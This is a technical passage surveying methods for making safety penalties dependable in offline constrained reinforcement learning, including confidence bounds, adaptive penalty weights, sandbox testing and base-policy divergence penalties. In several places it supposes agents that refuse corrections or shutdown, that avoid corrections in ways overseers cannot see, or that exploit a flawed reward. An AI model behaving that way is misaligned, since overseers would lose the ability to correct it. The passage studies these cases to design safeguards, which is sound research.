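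Offline constrained reinforcement learning gives a broader view of agents trained against estimated costs. The agent learns from a fixed set of records and has to keep its average cost below a limit, but it can't run its policy to find out what the cost is. Two papers from November 2026 test several methods on simulated robots and cars from the same benchmark: Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, and Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Counting the tasks in which the average cost exceeded the limit gives these totals:

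| Method | Keswani and colleagues, 26 tasks | Wang and Zhang, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 25 | 15 |
| COptiDICE | 24 | not tested |
| CDT | 16 | 11 |
| CPQ | 14 | 4 |
| LSPC | 11 | 8 |
| FISOR | 0 | 1 |
| GSCO | not tested | 0 |
| The paper's own method | 0 | 0 |

Some of the limits in the larger test were stricter, which may explain part of the difference between the columns. BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE, the two methods with the most violations, come closest to the usual form of a safety penalty. They subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight when the estimated cost is above the limit. This adjustment is of little use if the estimate is below the limit when the true cost is above it, because the weight then doesn't rise. *COptiDICE* (2022) warned that limiting the estimated cost can lead to violations in the real environment, and proposed limiting an upper bound on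 the cost instead.

Kim, Seo and colleagues tested agents on 38 tasks with looser limits. An agent that imitated the recorded episodes with acceptable costs exceeded the limit in 8 tasks, compared with 32 for BCQ-Lag and 25 for COptiDICE. Imitation needs no estimate of future cost, but it earned less reward on average. The researchers' own method, which repairs the cost estimate, stayed within every limit.

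An agent can violate its limit because of how it uses a cost estimate, not only because the estimate is bad. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), making the learned cost estimates worse increased violations only slightly. Many methods imitate recorded actions but weight each one exponentially by its estimated advantage over the alternatives. With the usual formula, overrating an action by three times the method's temperature setting multiplies its weight by 20. Keswani and colleagues replaced this weighting with updates whose variance grows only in proportion to the variance of the estimation error. When they restored the exponential weights, the agent exceeded its limit at several points during training on two tasks, while the version without them stayed below it.

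FISOR and the two papers' own methods mostly estimate whether the agent can still avoid every violation from its current state, rather than adding up future penalties. In a simulated driving problem where Wang and Zhang could calculate the right answer, their method wrongly classified 0.4 per cent of unsafe states as safe. FISOR made no such errors but wrongly classified 5.5 per cent of safe states as unsafe. This approach requires designers to list what counts as a violation, and general side-effect penalties were meant to make such a list unnecessary.

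Wang and Zhang also tried always choosing the candidate action with the lowest estimated cost. Over eight tasks, this led to a higher average cost than their full method, which uses those estimates only when the action it would normally take fails a safety check. One possible cause is that choosing the lowest estimate favours actions whose costs are underestimated. Another is that the estimates assume the agent will return to the recorded behaviour after one step, which it doesn't do.

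The same method can be too cautious in one task and unsafe in another. CPQ, which penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions, stayed within the safety limit in all nine driving tasks but earned less reward than the worst recorded episode. In Keswani and colleagues' test, it reached nearly 14 times the limit in a task where a ball has to run along a corridor.

A method can have a zero in the table even if one of its trained agents exceeded the cost limit, because the costs are averages over three training runs. On one navigation task, Keswani and colleagues' method had an average cost of 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 between runs. Costs can't be negative, so one of the three trained agents must have had a cost of nearly twice the limit.

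## Can error bounds, caution or fresh data make the penalty dependable?

Most of the agents described so far trained on a single estimate of each penalty or cost, with no indication of how wrong it might be. A confidence interval indicates how far off the estimate could be. If its assumptions hold, a method for making 95 per cent intervals produces a range that contains the true value in 95 per cent of datasets. Designers can then limit how often the penalty is too small by using the upper end of the range as the penalty.

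### A lower bound from 100,000 episodes

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) build such bounds from importance sampling. One test used 100,000 simulated episodes in which a car has to get up a hill within 20 steps. They rescaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and sought a 95 per cent confidence lower bound on the target policy's value. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but a single episode could in principle have produced one of more than a billion.

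The textbook method, Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts b × √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the sample average, where b is the largest possible value, n the number of episodes and δ the accepted chance of error. It gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that can't be negative. An inequality that also uses the sample variance gave −129,703. Thomas and colleagues cap every weighted reward, here at about 100, before they apply the inequality. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average also holds for the true average. Their bound no longer depends on the largest possible value, about a billion, and came to 0.154.

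This method needs no model of the world, but it assumes independent episodes, known action probabilities and a world that doesn't change. It remains valid when the target policy takes actions that never appear in the records, because leaving them out can only lower the estimate.

A penalty needs upper bounds too, which designers can get by applying the method to 1 minus the reward. But where data are missing, both bounds become useless. In the earlier example, 4,000 random episodes almost never contain nine no-ops in a row. When they don't, every weight is zero, so the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1. This interval is correct, but it is just the full range of possible values, which the designers knew before collecting any data.

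### Narrower intervals and a confident error

Jiang and Li say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use approximations. A popular one is the bootstrap, which makes many new datasets of the same size by drawing records at random from the original, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tested 95 per cent lower bounds on skewed data resembling weighted rewards. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the strict bound was never wrong, while a bootstrap bound was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, as intended.

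However, the bootstrap can't draw an episode that isn't in the data. The records in that example contain no run of nine no-ops, so every resampled dataset gives an estimate of 0 and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0, although the true value was 10.

Designers can also bootstrap the other estimators. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) bootstraps learned models of the world and reports needing far less data than methods based on importance sampling. Hao and colleagues bootstrap fitted Q evaluation. They resample whole episodes because the steps within an episode depend on each other, and they show that resampling single steps can give a badly wrong estimate of the error. Their guarantee holds for large datasets with good coverage and a complete model.

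Their method also estimates how the errors in two policies' values are correlated, which is useful for a penalty. If two values are each known to within ±1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their difference is known to within ±0.45. Subtracting one range from the other would give ±2.

All of this measures scatter, and a biased estimate can have very little scatter. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, used about 10,000 logged recommendations from a fashion website. The site had also run the target policy, which had a click rate of 0.00420. The direct method, which relies on a fitted model, gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474, which excluded the true rate. The intervals from importance sampling included it, but they were about 20 times as wide. Their width of about 0.008 was nearly twice the click rate.

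The same thing happened when they turned a public dataset on forest types into a decision problem. The direct method's interval was 0.679 to 0.688, but the true value was 0.729. On simulated data, the method's error didn't shrink as the number of records grew from 500 to 50,000. Lee and colleagues blame a poor model combined with limited overlap between the policies, and say a richer model could reduce the error. Still, a designer who chose the method with the narrowest interval would have been wrong in each of these tests.

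Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the model's errors on held-out cases, so its coverage doesn't depend on the model being accurate. With 99 held-out episodes, a margin equal to the 95th-smallest error will cover the next episode's result at least 95 per cent of the time, if that episode comes from the same source. When nobody has run the target policy, the held-out episodes come from a different policy and designers have to reweight them, which brings back the problem of large weights. The basic interval also covers the result of a single episode, whereas most penalties compare averages.

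### Charging the agent for uncertainty

Using the upper end of an interval as the penalty changes how often the delivery robot cuts through the gap. At λ = 1, it cuts through only if the penalty it uses is below 1. The true penalty is 1.5 when the jars are beside the gap and 0 when someone has moved the rack. The table shows how often the robot cuts through if the errors follow a bell curve and have no bias.

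| Standard error of the penalty | Plain estimate, jars there | Plain estimate, rack moved | Upper end of 95% interval, jars there | Upper end of 95% interval, rack moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24% | 85% | never | never |
| 0.35 | 8% | over 99% | 0.04% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | over 99% | under 0.001% | over 99% |

With a standard error of 0.7, the cautious penalty protects the jars by preventing every trip through the gap, whether or not there is anything to break. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 12 times as many recorded trips through the gap. With enough data, the cautious penalty prevents nearly all the damage with almost no downside.

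Without enough data, the agent ends up doing nothing, which always has a penalty of zero, so it collects no data that could narrow the intervals. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* makes this outcome explicit by returning "No Solution Found" when the algorithm can't show that its candidate policy meets a threshold set by the user. That is sensible for an advertiser who can keep using a working policy, but less so for an agent that has to act at every step.

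The guarantees also weaken when an agent can choose among many options. If the upper bound for each of ten routes independently has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is too low. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the data to search for a candidate policy and test only that candidate on the rest. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use all the data for both purposes. They add noise to the selection, which limits how much it can depend on any one record, and return a policy only if it passes on every outcome they want to protect. On data about text-message campaigns, their method found acceptable policies up to four times as often as other approaches. It applies to single decisions where the action probabilities are known and none is close to zero.

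These methods check one finished policy, while a penalty used in training needs a bound for every comparison the agent makes. For a million bounds that assume a bell curve to all hold with 95 per cent confidence, designers would have to make the margins about three times as wide as for a single bound. They would also have to rely on the bell curve far out in its tails, where it is least reliable. None of these intervals allows for hidden confounders, which need the separate bounds described earlier.

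### Correcting λ after each loss

Overman and Bayati take a different approach. They leave the penalty's errors alone and adjust its weight according to what happens:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × (ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the loss observed after step t, between 0 and 1, α is the loss rate the designers will accept, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. They prove that the average loss up to step t is at most

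α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always takes its default action. If λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 2, the second term is 21/(t + 1). The bound is 26 per cent after 100 steps and 5.2 per cent after 10,000. In other words, the agent can cause at most 21 more losses than the 5 per cent target allows, however long it runs.

This holds for any sequence of situations and doesn't require accurate scores. If a poor network halves every penalty, the rule can compensate by doubling λ. But a penalty of exactly zero stays zero however large λ is, so the proof assumes that every action except the default has a positive penalty. The network in the earlier example, which ignores the jars, would break this assumption.

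The default action must again be harmless, and someone has to observe the losses. Short delays and random errors that average out weaken the bound only slightly, but unnoticed losses weaken it more. If the operators notice half of the broken jars, the rule will keep the noticed rate near 5 per cent while the true rate is near 10 per cent.

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on a text-based adventure game in which some actions violate ethical principles. One language model scored actions by how well they served the game's objectives, and five smaller models each scored them on one ethical concern, such as honesty. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

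| | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The rates came close to their targets, and Overman and Bayati attribute the excess at 5 per cent to the short runs. The default was whichever available action had the fewest violations, so the test relied on an assessment of every option before the agent chose, which few real agents will have.

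The rule also relies on harm occurring, because it lowers λ after every harmless step and the agent becomes less cautious until it causes harm. Setting α to 0 would stop λ from falling and would limit the total to 21 losses in the example above, but even one loss may be unacceptable. Overman and Bayati warn that their method controls a long-run rate and is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend also monitoring individual actions.

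### Ten thousand runs without an accident

Rare accidents are a problem for every method that learns from outcomes. If each run has an independent chance p of an accident, the chance of 10,000 runs without one is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent at p = 0.0003. So after 10,000 accident-free runs, the accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day would average about three accidents a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million at the same confidence would take about 3 million accident-free runs, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the policy changes.

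Those runs must be of the target policy. In the earlier 20-step example, a million episodes recorded under another policy gave about as much information as 50 runs of the target policy. Even if 50 runs produce no accidents, the true accident rate could still be almost 6 per cent.

A rare disaster can still dominate an average. If refusing a correction leads to a loss of 100,000 one time in 10,000, that risk lowers the value of refusing by 10. A thousand recorded refusals would include no such disaster 90 per cent of the time, and the estimated value would then be too high by 10. A bootstrap interval would also miss the risk, because the data would contain no disasters to resample.

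### Running the policy where it can do no harm

The most direct way to get the missing data is to run the target policy in a sandbox, a copy of the agent's surroundings that the designers can reset. They can try each of two actions from the same state, follow the target policy after each, and repeat. The average difference is the quantity many penalties use. In the earlier example, the value after a refusal had a standard deviation of 3, so ten refusals gave a standard error of 0.95. Nine hundred sandbox runs would reduce it to 0.1.

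That precision applies only to the sandbox. A software agent's files and programs are easy to copy, but the people who would respond to a refusal are not. A robot's sandbox is usually a simulator, which reproduces the real world imperfectly. Using the real system instead can take too long. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025) mention in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* that each step in the cooling system of a Google data centre takes five minutes. At that rate, a million steps would take more than nine years.

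Chen and colleagues ask which policy should collect the data when designers have to use the real system. The target policy is often a poor choice. Suppose it takes a common action worth 1 90 per cent of the time, and a rare action worth 20 the other 10 per cent. Its value is 2.9, but the results of single runs have a standard deviation of 5.7. If the designers instead took the rare action 69 per cent of the time and reweighted the results, every run would give 2.9.

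If the rare action is dangerous, this makes the danger nearly seven times as frequent. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise the variance while limiting the expected cost of collecting the data to at most (1 + ε) times the cost of running the target policy. In grid worlds with ε = 0, their method incurred about 15 per cent less cost per episode than running the target policy, while the best earlier method incurred 60 per cent more. Their method matched the accuracy of 1,000 ordinary episodes at 42.5 per cent of their total cost. On five simulated robots, the reduction was between 25 and 57.5 per cent.

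However, the limit is relative, so if the target policy is to refuse shutdown, collecting data may be as dangerous as refusing shutdown. Chen and colleagues say that designers could set an absolute limit instead, but that there might be no policy that satisfies it. The calculation also relies on costs estimated from earlier records, so nobody could check the limit before the first refusals. Hudson's schedule of occasional refusals during training has the same problem.

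### Asking experts about actions nobody took

People can sometimes supply the missing outcomes from their knowledge. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking clinicians what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

Simply adding an expert's answers about untaken actions to the records biases the estimate. In Tang and Wiens's example, two situations are equally common, and the reward is 1 in the first and 0 in the second regardless of the action, so every policy is worth 0.5. If the expert comments on an untaken action only in the first situation, the enlarged dataset contains two cases of the first situation for every case of the second, and the estimate for a new policy becomes 2/3. Tang and Wiens correct this by giving each original case a total weight of one and dividing that weight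 between the real outcome and the expert's answers. An action then needs to appear in either the records or the answers, a weaker condition than ordinary coverage.

But the experts' errors carry over into the estimate. If an action never occurs in the records and experts overrate it by 0.7 on average, the estimated value of always taking it is 0.7 too high, which was enough to break the jars. In tasks with several decisions, the experts also have to predict the same Q-value that the designers were trying to find.

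*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' or language models' answers only to fit the model inside a doubly robust estimator. Real outcomes then correct the model, so bad answers add variance but no bias. This protection doesn't extend to relevant actions that the behaviour policy never takes.

Asking an expert for more answers can make the estimate worse. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses an action 10 per cent of the time, and the action has ten recorded outcomes with a standard deviation of 2. If the expert's answers vary just as much but average 1 point too high, then by the paper's formula for a single action, two answers help most and six or more are worse than none. In simulated clinical decisions and in a teaching task with answers from a language model, choosing the questions well reduced the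 mean squared error by 21 and 11 per cent respectively compared with asking nothing, so typical errors fell by about 11 and 5 per cent.

### Comparing the agent with a policy that does run

A designer can also use a penalty that doesn't depend on the value of unrun policies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) penalise an agent for visiting states and taking actions that differ from those of a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. Both policies are run, so fresh data about both are available throughout training.

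Their aim is to keep an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. In one simulation, self-driving cars earn more when the average speed of traffic rises, and they learn to block a motorway's slip road so that the cars already on the motorway can go faster. Speed is a good guide to traffic flow when people drive normally, but people hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure from the base policy by

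χ² = E_π[ d^π(s, a)/d^base(s, a) − 1 ]

where d is again the discounted share of time that a policy spends in a state taking an action. If people at the workshop door cut through 1 per cent of the time, an agent that did so 10 per cent of the time would have a χ² of 0.8 for that decision. One that always cut through would have a χ² of 99.

Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one under the base policy. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations, they prove that

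true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (measured improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With r = 0.8, a measured improvement of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. The designers have to guess r because they don't know the true reward. The agent also must not do anything that the base policy never does.

The results below are true rewards, with the first and third columns in thousands. They are for a χ² penalty on states and actions.

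| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward with penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented disaster in all three simulations. It allowed about 85 per cent of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11 per cent in pandemic policy, where good solutions evidently differ greatly from the base policy. These figures use the best penalty weight for each task, which the researchers chose using the true reward.

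Penalising differences in actions alone, the usual practice for language models, worked less well. Even with the best weight, it didn't improve on the base policy in insulin dosing or pandemic policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions, but it eventually takes a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

For corrigibility, the base policy could be one that accepts every correction. Because that policy never refuses, the penalty for refusing would in theory be unlimited, and nobody would have to estimate what refusing leads to. But the agent would still have its original reason to avoid corrections, and could avoid them in any way that the recorded states don't reveal.

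A limit on divergence from the base policy doesn't measure harm, so it penalises a harmless new route as heavily as an equally unusual route that breaks jars. It also permits whatever damage the base policy does. If people in the workshop break a jar once a week, the limit allows the robot to break jars just as often.
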